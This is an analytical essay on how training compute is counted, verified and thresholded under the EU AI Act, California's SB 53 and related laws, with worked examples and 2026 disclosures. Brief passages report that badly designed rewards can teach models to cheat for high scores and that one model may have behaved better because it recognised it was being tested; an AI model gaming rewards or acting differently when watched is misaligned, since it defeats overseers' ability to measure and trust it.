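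None of this guidance has the force of law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that the Frontier Model Forum represents industry interests. The paper's first principle is to count all the compute a project uses, so it would include experiments and discarded versions that the Forum leaves out.

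### Estimates close to the threshold

Suppose Halden, the developer in the earlier examples, plans a new run and estimates it at 8.5 × 10^25 operations. With a 30% margin in each direction, the true total could be from about 6 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26. Halden's best estimate is below the 10^26 threshold, but the range includes it. With the same margin, the range includes the threshold for any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26. The 30% comes from EU guidance, where the threshold is ten times lower, so the equivalent estimate there is 8.5 × 10^24.

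The guidelines require a developer to estimate its total training compute before it starts the large pretraining run. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is lower, the developer must track its compute and notify the Commission once it knows that the total has crossed the threshold or will do so. A European Halden with an estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 operations would file nothing at first.

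That works for uncertainty about the plan, which disappears as Halden learns how many tokens the run uses, but not for uncertainty about the counting method, which does not shrink during the run. If Halden's formula gives 8.5 × 10^25 operations and its chip records give 1.2 × 10^26, more training will not reconcile them.

Erben and colleagues recommend taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates, an average that gives more weight to the smaller one. For Halden, the harmonic mean is 9.95 × 10^25, just under the threshold, while the ordinary average is 1.025 × 10^26, just over it. There is no obvious reason for a reporting rule to favour not reporting. Requiring a report whenever either estimate crosses the threshold would be simpler, and an unnecessary filing is only a small burden.

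### Who could check a reported number

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined the EU AI Act, the revoked Biden order and Britain's voluntary arrangements. All three rely on developers' self-reported figures, and none established an independent technical way to check them.

A regulator can still ask for records. EU developers must document the computing resources and energy used for a model and give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request, with some exemptions for open-source models. The office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Erben and colleagues would have developers keep the records needed to check a count: the cluster's specifications for each phase of training, the utilisation, the duration, the model's parameter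 counts and the assumptions behind the estimate. They would accept cluster-wide averages, because logs from 100,000 separate chips would be unmanageable.

With those records, the regulator can calculate the total both ways and compare the results. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a violation. That test is so loose that Halden could report a run of 3 × 10^26 operations as 6 × 10^25, a fifth of its true size, and pass.

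The comparison can also be circular. Developers commonly calculate utilisation from the number of tokens their chips process per second, and they convert tokens to operations with the same formula used to count operations from the model. The two methods then share an input, so their agreement shows only that the developer's arithmetic is correct. A useful check needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as the chips' activity counters.

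Cloud providers are the best source outside the developer. In the worked example, the provider's bill would show 50,000 chips for 500 hours, or 25 million chip-hours. Multiplying that by the chips' peak speed gives a ceiling of 9 × 10^25 operations. A regulator could use this ceiling to reject a report of 2 × 10^26, but not to detect a developer that understated its utilisation and reported 1.8 × 10^25. Ansari rates billing records as usable now. They do not cover a developer's own data centres, and if a developer splits work among several providers, no single provider has records of all of it. European regulators also face the problem that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

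Electricity meters provide a rough second check. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, drew one kilowatt, the example run would use 25 million kilowatt-hours. A much lower reading would suggest that the chips had not run as the developer described. But a meter cannot distinguish training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* combined power with memory and network signals to estimate operations, with a median error of about 10%, which rose to about 25% when the author tried to fool the system.

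An inspector could also add up all the work a data centre's owner has declared and compare the total with what the chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes this as a way to show that no capacity remains for a secret training run. Recomputation makes this check harder, because a gap between the two figures might come from harmless repetition or from training a second model.

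Erben and colleagues suggest estimating a model's training compute from its test scores. This could expose a flagrant lie, but better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given score, so a surprisingly capable model is only weak evidence of a false report. Employees may be more useful, because an engineer on the project would know which figures were wrong, and EU law already protects people who report breaches of the Act.

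The most direct check would come from the chips. Nvidia's H100 has counters that track operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against a developer that wants to cheat. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor would attach a receipt to every intermediate result, recording the operations that produced it, and an inspector could trace the receipts back to the start of training and add up the operations. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would take another four years before enough data centres have it. Even if work began today, regulators would depend on invoices, meters and developers' own logs until at least 2032.

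## Deciding what belongs to one training run

A developer can count every operation its chips perform and still not know whether it has to file a report, because the threshold applies to one run and somebody has to decide which operations that run includes. Futures exchanges settle the equivalent question when they write the contract. AI developers copy models, retrain them, combine them and use them to teach other models, so a compute rule has to answer four questions:

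1. When does the run start and end?
2. Which models does it produce?
3. Whose compute does it include, if other models or other companies contributed?
4. Does later training add to the same total?

What counts as part of a training run can affect the compute total far more than the counting method, which typically changes it by a factor of about 1.4. Halden's small distilled model took 10^24 operations to train, but including the 2 × 10^26 used to train its teacher would make the total about 200 times larger.

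The main texts all add later training by the same developer. On most other cases, the two American ones are silent.

| Case | SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill | European Commission guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning months later | Added | Added | Added |
| Small experiments, abandoned branches | Not mentioned | Left out | Left out |
| Private synthetic data (text written by a model) | Not mentioned | Added, including discarded samples | Left out if other models could reuse it |
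| Training the teacher used for distillation | Not mentioned | Left out | Left out |
| Merged models | Not mentioned | Training of all the merged weights added | Shared base counted once, then each branch |
| Another company's fine-tune | Unclear | One-third test | Left open |

### Where a run starts and ends

Before committing to a large run, a developer trains many small models to test its ideas. The European Commission's guidelines exclude these experiments from the count because they define a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pretraining run that builds its general abilities. The Commission reasons that experiments improve the final model only through what people learn from them. Erben and colleagues agree, and compare experiments to published research, which also helps every later model but isn't added to the total. Counting experiments would also give a developer that needed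 many attempts a higher total than one that built the same model on its first attempt.

Abandoned runs are harder to count. Suppose a developer stops at 6 × 10^25 operations because training has gone wrong, returns to a copy of the weights saved at 4 × 10^25, and trains that copy for another 5 × 10^25. The finished model results from 9 × 10^25 operations, but the chips performed 1.1 × 10^26. Leaving out the bad stretch is reasonable if the developer deletes the weights it produced, but a developer that keeps them has a second model.

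A developer may also abandon a run that would have crossed the threshold. California's SB 53 covers anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and intends to use enough compute, so a developer that plans to use 2 × 10^26 operations is covered from the first day of training, even if it stops a tenth of the way through.

None of these texts defines when a training run ends. The guidelines treat everything the developer later does to a model as part of the same model's life, whether before or after release. The EU AI Act is less clear, because Recital 111, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, describes cumulative compute as covering work meant to improve the model "prior to deployment". A developer could argue that training after release falls outside that description, and a court would have to decide. Erben and colleagues expect the boundaries to become even less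 clear as developers move towards continuous training, which has no separate runs to count.

### Adding later training

SB 53 deals with episodic training in its definition of a frontier model, which counts compute from the original run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The FRONTIER Act bill has almost the same wording, with "substantial" in place of "material".

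Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations in January. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the model further, with 1.5 × 10^25 operations in May and 0.9 × 10^25 in September.

| Training | Operations | Cumulative total |
|---|---|---|
| January, pretraining | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| May, first update | 1.5 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| September, second update | 0.9 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^26 |

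The model crosses the 10^26 threshold a little more than halfway through the September update, which uses less than a tenth of that much compute. Anyone watching for large runs would miss this. The developer will know only if it has kept a running total of the model's training compute since January, perhaps across several teams that each trained it for their own purposes.

Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. Read literally, that would excuse this developer from tracking the September update, which is about 9% of the total and takes the model over the threshold. They argue that thresholds work on the scale of factors of ten, so an error of 20% hardly matters. That is fair for an estimate of one big run, but less convincing for a total that grows in small steps, because small updates are then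 all that is left to count.

Continued pretraining is a less obvious gap. The developer trains a finished model to predict more text, for example to teach it a new language. Neither American text mentions this by name. Under SB 53, a large amount of it would presumably be a "material modification", which the law does not define. The FRONTIER Act bill defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as a new feature or the release of its weights. But a developer can release weights without any further training, and months of continued pretraining might not change how a model is deployed. The definition also applies only to models that are already frontier models, so it can't be used to decide whether a model has become one. The bill would give an official at the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria for these modifications. Those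 criteria, or a separate definition for counting, would need to cover continued pretraining.

### When a model makes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, a model is trained on its own attempts at a task, and generating those attempts can take more compute than training on them. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so if a model generates ten attempts of equal length and is trained only on the best one, generation takes more than three times as much compute as training.

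Erben and colleagues examine an extreme case, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Before each move it searched possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations. Training on the result took about 10^11. Counting only the operations that update the weights would leave out more than 99% of the compute.

They would count the search as part of the training run, because they include any computation that either updates the final model's weights directly or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's positions reflected how well it played at the time, and they would have been much less useful for training a different program.

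Synthetic data usually fails this test. If a model writes a million maths problems with solutions, any developer can train on them, so Erben and colleagues treat them like a textbook. The Commission, by contrast, counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not public. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the operations for all 100, since it needed all of them to find the best 10. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

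The Commission's position fits the Act better, since recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. Including it can also change the total substantially. According to the research group Epoch AI, generating synthetic data accounted for about 25% of the pretraining compute budget for phi-4, though that model is known for using an unusual amount of it. This compute can be hard to count when the data comes from another company's model, as phi-4's did from GPT-4o. The developer can see how many tokens it received but may have to guess how many operations each one took.

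The second case in Erben and colleagues' study concerns auxiliary models, which help to train another model without becoming part of it. The Allen Institute for AI used several for Tülu 405B. A pool of models, including an earlier version of Tülu, answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The researchers then paired better answers with worse ones and trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. This method also compares the model with a frozen copy of an earlier version, so the copy must process every pair too.

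Erben and colleagues would count the training and the frozen copy's work, because no other model can use the copy's output. They would leave out writing and grading the answers, because another developer could reuse the graded answers. The counted work comes to about 5 × 10^20 operations, or 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10^25 used for the original model. Tülu's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

Erben and colleagues class Tülu's graded answers as reusable and AlphaGo Zero's Go positions as not reusable, but the distinction is less firm than these two cases suggest. Some of the answers came from an earlier version of Tülu, much as the positions came from AlphaGo Zero. The classification makes a negligible difference for Tülu, but it could affect whether a developer has to report a model that spends a third of its compute on attempts at software tasks.

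### Distillation and the limits of the usual sum

In an article written with policy writers at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI separates the compute behind a distilled model into three parts: training the student, running the teacher to generate the student's training data, and training the teacher. The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher. Running the teacher appears to count under the rule on synthetic data when its output is private.

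The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 had a broader rule. It treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment removed this provision. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

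Halden's distilled model might not have been covered by the original law anyway. On chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation, 10^24 operations take about 700,000 chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, that costs about $2 million, excluding the cost of running the teacher model.

A student inherits what its teacher learned, which is a reason to count the teacher's training toward the student's total. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. But one teacher can have fifty students. If the teacher's training took 2 × 10^26 operations, all fifty would cross a threshold of 10^26, even one small enough to run on a phone. And if the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer probably does not know the figure. A rule could instead require the developer to name the teacher in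 its report without adding the teacher's operations to the total, but this helps only with students that are large enough to require a report or whose developer the regulator has a reason to ask.

EU law may already cover some student models in another way. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends, so it treats anything the provider develops downstream of the large pretraining run as the same model. Under this definition, a student that Halden distilled from its own January model could share the teacher's obligations, even though the student's count excludes the teacher's operations. The guidelines give no example that settles whether it would.

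Beyond distillation, Epoch AI criticizes the usual method, which the Biden order followed, for counting only pretraining and post-training. This method omits the reward models that score attempts during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI's researchers partly credited such models for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also omits the compute used when models generate entire practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes, as they did for Kimi K2. The Commission's guidelines count more than the usual method does, but they exclude the training of reward models.

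Even a complete count would treat all operations alike, though some improve a model much more than others. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of graduate-level science questions and o1 scored 77%, after extra training that Epoch AI thinks used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Part of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering, which is not training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer example. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% after reinforcement learning that used about a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute.

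Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, also argued that the EU's threshold could miss reasoning models unless regulators interpreted "cumulative" compute quite broadly. The Commission's later guidelines interpreted it fairly broadly, to include compute used to generate private synthetic data and to train a model after release, but they could not extend it to the compute a model uses to answer a question.

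Epoch AI would still accept compute thresholds as a first filter, but it suggests combining them with capability tests or regulating organisations instead of models. A reporting rule can respond by asking for separate compute figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, so that a regulator can see shifts between them that would not be visible in the total.

### Merged models

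A developer can average the weights of two models to make a third, which takes almost no compute. Suppose it pretrains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations, trains two copies separately with another 1.5 × 10^25 each, and merges them. Adding the two copies' full totals would count the base twice and give 1.9 × 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count the base once and add the further training of both copies, for 1.1 × 10^26. Neither copy exceeds 10^26 on its own, so the developer crosses that threshold only when it merges them, which takes a few minutes.

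They suggest a different rule for a developer that builds a mixture-of-experts model out of existing models. They would count only the training compute of the largest one, so a model built from ten that took 10^25 operations each would have a total of 10^25. Their reason is that they expect the combination to use existing abilities and not to create many new ones. They admit that developers could exploit this rule and that regulators might later have to add up the compute of all ten. The Commission's guidelines already require developers to include the training compute behind any existing weights that they build into a model. That rule is safer, at least for models that the same company trained.

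### When another company continues the training

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further. Requiring every company that does so to report would bring in thousands of small fine-tunes, so the Commission uses a one-third test. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. This test is only indicative, and when the Commission published the guidelines in 2025, it expected few modifications to meet the test.

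A proportional threshold makes some sense because training on a given amount of new text takes more operations on a larger model. A fixed one would be stricter for people who modify large models than for people who make the same change to small ones.

If the company does not know the original's training compute and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. For models with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Suppose a company adds 10^25 operations to a model that took 9 × 10^25. If it knows the original figure, its threshold is 3 × 10^25 and it has no duties as a provider. If it neither knows nor can estimate that figure, the fixed threshold applies, so it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission of it. Its documentation need only cover the modification, as the Commission confirms in its General FAQ.

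The test also leaves a gap just above the EU threshold. Suppose one company pretrains an open model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold. But the addition is only 31% of the original, so the second company is not normally a provider, and the first company has no duty to count training done by another company. Neither company has to notify the Commission unless the Commission designates the model, which the Act allows for models of equivalent capability.

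Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service while the weights stay on the developer's computers, so it is not always obvious who modified the model. The Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding this, which would tend to make the developer responsible. That is sensible, since the developer has the records.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the one-third test. Its definition of a frontier model includes compute from the original training run and doesn't specify who performed that run, so a fine-tune of an open model could bring the total above 10^26 operations. But a "frontier developer" is someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute for the model. On the most natural reading, a company that adds 2 × 10^25 operations to someone else's 9 × 10^25 has trained a frontier model but is not a frontier developer, so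 it has no duties under the law.

### Five siblings from one base

Suppose the developer makes five copies of the base model, which took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, instead of updating it twice. It then trains each copy for a different purpose, such as coding, law or biology, with another 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Each copy's total is 9.5 × 10^25, just under the threshold, so the developer would most likely have nothing to report under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act bill. But it would have used 1.55 × 10^26 operations in all (8 × 10^25 for the base model and 7.5 × 10^25 for the five copies).

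Whether that is a failure depends on what the rule is meant to count. A rule could apply the threshold to each model, to each family of models descended from one pretraining run, or to everything a developer trains over a period such as the past twelve months.

| What the developer trained | Highest total for one model | Highest total for one family | Developer's total over twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
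| Base and two updates, all this year | 1.04 × 10^26 | 1.04 × 10^26 | 1.04 × 10^26 |
| Base and five siblings, all this year | 9.5 × 10^25 | 1.55 × 10^26 | 1.55 × 10^26 |
| Base two years ago, two updates this year | 1.04 × 10^26 | 1.04 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Twenty unrelated models of 6 × 10^24 each | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

Counting compute separately for each model has the best scientific justification. Compute predicts a model's capabilities only if it was used to train that model, and training a developer's law model does nothing for its biology model. If the concern is a single dangerous system, five models trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP each are no worse than one. But the developer decides what to call a model, and it could divide its work to keep each total low. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from ordinary product development.

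Counting compute across a model family removes most of the advantage of splitting a run, and the regulator does not have to prove what the developer intended. It also suits the way developers work, since a flaw or dangerous ability in the base model is likely to appear in all five models built from it. Its weakness is that the total of 1.55 × 10^26 operations is not the training compute of any one model. A developer with a harmless base model could cross the threshold by adding enough versions for different languages. It is also unclear which models belong to a family once developers distil and merge them. Nobody could count all of the outsiders' fine-tuning of open weights, so the rule would have to cover only companies under common control.

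The Commission's guidelines support both approaches. Their broad definition of a model would probably make the five siblings one model, but their general rule is to count the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and no sibling contributed to another's capabilities. The choice between them does not matter in the EU for these five, because the base model's compute alone is far above 10^25 FLOP, but it would matter for a family one-tenth the size.

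A regulator that counts all the compute a developer uses for training in a year doesn't have to define a run or a model. It can also compare the total directly with cloud invoices and chip records. Epoch AI mentions regulating whole organisations as a way to avoid disputes over which compute to include, and spending or revenue tests work on the same principle.

However, activity is a poor guide to capability. In the table, twenty minor models cross the threshold, while a model that took 1.04 × 10^26 operations does not, because its pretraining is too old to count. A longer period would include that pretraining, but it would add more minor models too. The developer's total also excludes any base model it downloaded from someone else.

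For a confidential report, the family count seems the best trigger, because an unnecessary filing is a small burden and the report can still give each model's total separately. A developer with five sibling models would file one report listing 8 × 10^25 for the base and 1.5 × 10^25 for each branch. Duties that can delay a release should instead depend on the model being released.

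## Where to set the disclosure threshold and how to move it

A rule that specifies which operations to count also needs a threshold for the total. The usual argument for a high threshold is that models trained with more compute are more capable and so can cause more harm, and that few developers can afford that much compute. A high threshold would therefore cover the worrying models and exempt everyone else. This argument was easier to defend in 2023, when the Biden order introduced a threshold of 10^26 operations, than it is now.

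### From compute to capability

The evidence that compute improves models comes from experiments in which researchers train many models of different sizes by the same method. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the results with a formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

loss ≈ E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

Loss measures prediction error. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. If a developer divides its compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the error above E. But the constants A and B hold only for one training method and one kind of text. With a better method, a smaller run reaches the same loss.

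Sara Hooker, an AI researcher then at Cohere, focused on this weakness in her 2024 critique, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed number to work. One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, a 2024 Meta model that outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the previous year with more than twenty times as many weights. The gap in training operations is narrower because Meta trained its model on far more text. By the six-operations formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and the Llama model about 7 × 10^23. That is still a fivefold reduction in roughly seven months, which is a large change for a fixed threshold to accommodate.

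### The disclosures of 4 December 2026

Companies usually keep their training compute secret, so arguments like Hooker's have had to rely on older or open models. That changed when Anthropic revealed that most of its 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification by McCandlish that the total includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

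Anthropic did not say which models it meant. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute on the forum LessWrong, guesses in a reply to backslashN that several Opus models were below the threshold and that the larger Mythos and Fable models were probably above it. He puts Fable 5 at perhaps 3 × 10^26. If he is right, a 10^26 rule still covers the company's strongest models, but not every model near the frontier.

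The counting rules could matter here too. Suppose a model took 8 × 10^25 operations, excluding those used to generate private synthetic data, and generating that data took a quarter of the full compute budget, as it did for phi-4's pretraining. The total would be about 1.07 × 10^26 under the European Commission's method, but the model would stay below the threshold under a method that excluded synthetic data generation.

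Anthropic had not expected its models to stay this small. In March 2025 it told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note quoted by Willison (2025). Kaplan now thinks that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26, even without limiting the pace of its research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so a company can use an enormous amount of compute even if none of its training runs is very large.

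### Pretraining loss as an alternative

Kaplan was mainly writing about a different measure, pretraining loss. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the pretraining loss of his company's models and suggested that laboratories use it to set common limits. Each laboratory would agree not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

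A model's loss depends on the probability it gives to the text that actually comes next. If it gives the correct token a probability of 40%, the loss on that token is −ln(0.4), or about 0.92, and at 50% the loss is about 0.69. The average loss over a large body of text the model has not seen measures how well it predicts, regardless of how the model was produced. Kaplan considers loss a much better guide to capability than total training compute.

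It misses a lot, however, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared it with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. A compute threshold would probably have had the same flaw, since OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its largest model when it came out. Epoch AI found that the industry's best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

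Scores for Anthropic's newer models track loss more closely, but not perfectly. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.237 and the score rose from 169.9 to 179.4. But an unreleased model from August had both a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) and a lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

The relationship also shifts over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Improvement in capability scores has not sped up nearly as much, as 机器之心 notes, citing the same analysis.

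Kaplan also objects that developers could get around a limit on loss. Customers don't pay for loss directly, so developers could easily make it look worse, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. They could also pretrain smaller models and rely on more intense reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to seek high scores by cheating.

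A reporting rule would give developers less reason to do either, because a filing does not stop anyone from training. But the regulator would need a common test set to compare companies. OpenAI measured its loss on text from its own codebase, so its 0.904 cannot be meaningfully compared with Anthropic's 0.250.

### Faster progress without faster growth in compute

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a related conclusion about compute after Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared a month before Kaplan's article. According to findings quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's capability scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident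 that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. Training compute may still have been growing, but a regulator watching its growth would have seen no sign of the change. The public cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably caused most of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives more weight to the chips that run experiments. He models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and nothing else changes, progress is 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress is twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become faster would want to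 give them more chips, and he estimates that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

If he is right, compute still matters a great deal, but much of the relevant compute goes to experiments that the Commission's guidelines exclude from a model's total. A developer-wide total for the year could include those experiments, which is a reason to collect that figure even if the threshold applies to something else.

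### From capability to risk

A more capable model is generally more useful to someone who wants to do harm with it. But a general index averages over many skills, and the danger often comes from just one. The Biden order partly accounted for this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold.

A model's own conduct also doesn't necessarily get worse as it becomes more capable. Anthropic ran automated audits for misaligned behaviour on four models from the same round of post-training. 机器之心 reports that the scores, where lower is better, fell as the models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan treats this as preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested and may have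 behaved better as a result. The audits do not measure what a criminal could do with each model, which is where capability is most obviously a problem.

Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds withstands most of these criticisms, because they want compute used only as a first filter, not to decide which precautions a developer must take. A closer look can correct false alarms, but nobody takes a closer look at the models the filter misses. The December disclosures are about such misses, so they weaken even this modest defence. A regulator that wants a filter should set the threshold lower than seems necessary and keep some way of asking about models below the threshold.

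### How many models each threshold covers

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028 (90% ranges). They also expected the number of new models crossing each line to increase each year. The number of filers would be much smaller, because these figures count models rather than companies.

Since then, the 10^26 range has become harder to trust. Kumar and Manning extrapolated from growth in training compute, but Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models below 10^26 operations, and OpenAI spent 18 months improving a model it had already pretrained. These developments affect the 10^25 range less, because a model can use far fewer than 10^26 operations and still exceed 10^25.

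Frequent releases also make it less clear what counts as a separate model. Nesov suspects that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with additional pretraining, in which case the three Fable releases of 2026 might be one model trained further between releases. This ambiguity alone can make a forecast of model counts wrong by a factor of three.

### The dispute over 10^25

By October 2026, a draft bill that treats models above 10^25 as frontier models was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says Anthropic wrote it. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

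Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. He argued that smaller companies would struggle with the cost of compliance while well-funded laboratories absorbed it. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that leading models take roughly 10^27 operations to train, so the proposed threshold of 10^25 is about a hundred times too low to single them out.

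Four days later, Anthropic's disclosures weakened the comparison with 10^27. If some Claude models pushed the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold. The largest runs may still be as large as Sacks says. Nesov guesses that the pretraining run Anthropic has postponed until January 2027 will use 1.5 × 10^27 operations. But a threshold close to the largest runs would miss several models that compete with the ones those runs produce.

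According to IT之家, McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he thinks the company trains more efficiently and would have more models between 10^25 and 10^26. That is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules mainly for its competitors. It does not rebut Sacks's point about cost, since a company of Anthropic's size can pay for compliance far more easily than a startup can.

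Whether startups would reach the threshold depends on the price of training. At the rates used earlier for Halden's distilled model, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $21 million. On the same assumptions, a training cost of a few tens of millions of dollars would put Claude 3.7 Sonnet somewhat above 10^25, so the lower threshold would have narrowly covered one of the best models of early 2025.

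The price is falling, though. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that operations per dollar increase by a factor of about 1.35 a year. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $8.5 million after three years and less than $5 million after five. Sacks therefore has a point about "eventually", but "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration because most software companies use models that others have trained.

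His objection is much stronger against audits and safety plans than against a confidential form. A company that can spend $21 million on one training run can take a few days to report it. Legislators can protect startups from the heavier duties without moving the compute threshold by adding a test of the developer's revenue or spending.

### A number that goes out of date

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes C operations to train today would take C / 6^t operations after t years. For example, one that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year.

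Meanwhile, the largest runs have been growing. Redwood Research estimated in May 2025 that training compute was increasing about 3.5-fold a year, from a 2.6-fold increase in spending and the 1.35-fold improvement in operations per dollar. To keep covering roughly the same number of developers, a threshold would have to rise at about that rate.

| Years from now | Threshold that follows one capability | Threshold that keeps pace with the largest runs |
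|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.3 × 10^27 |

The ratio between the two columns grows by a factor of 21 every year, so no single threshold can serve both purposes for long. A lot of the disagreement over thresholds comes from people who want the number to follow different columns. Sacks wants the rule to cover only the leading companies of the day, which means raising the threshold, while someone worried about a particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks, needs it to fall.

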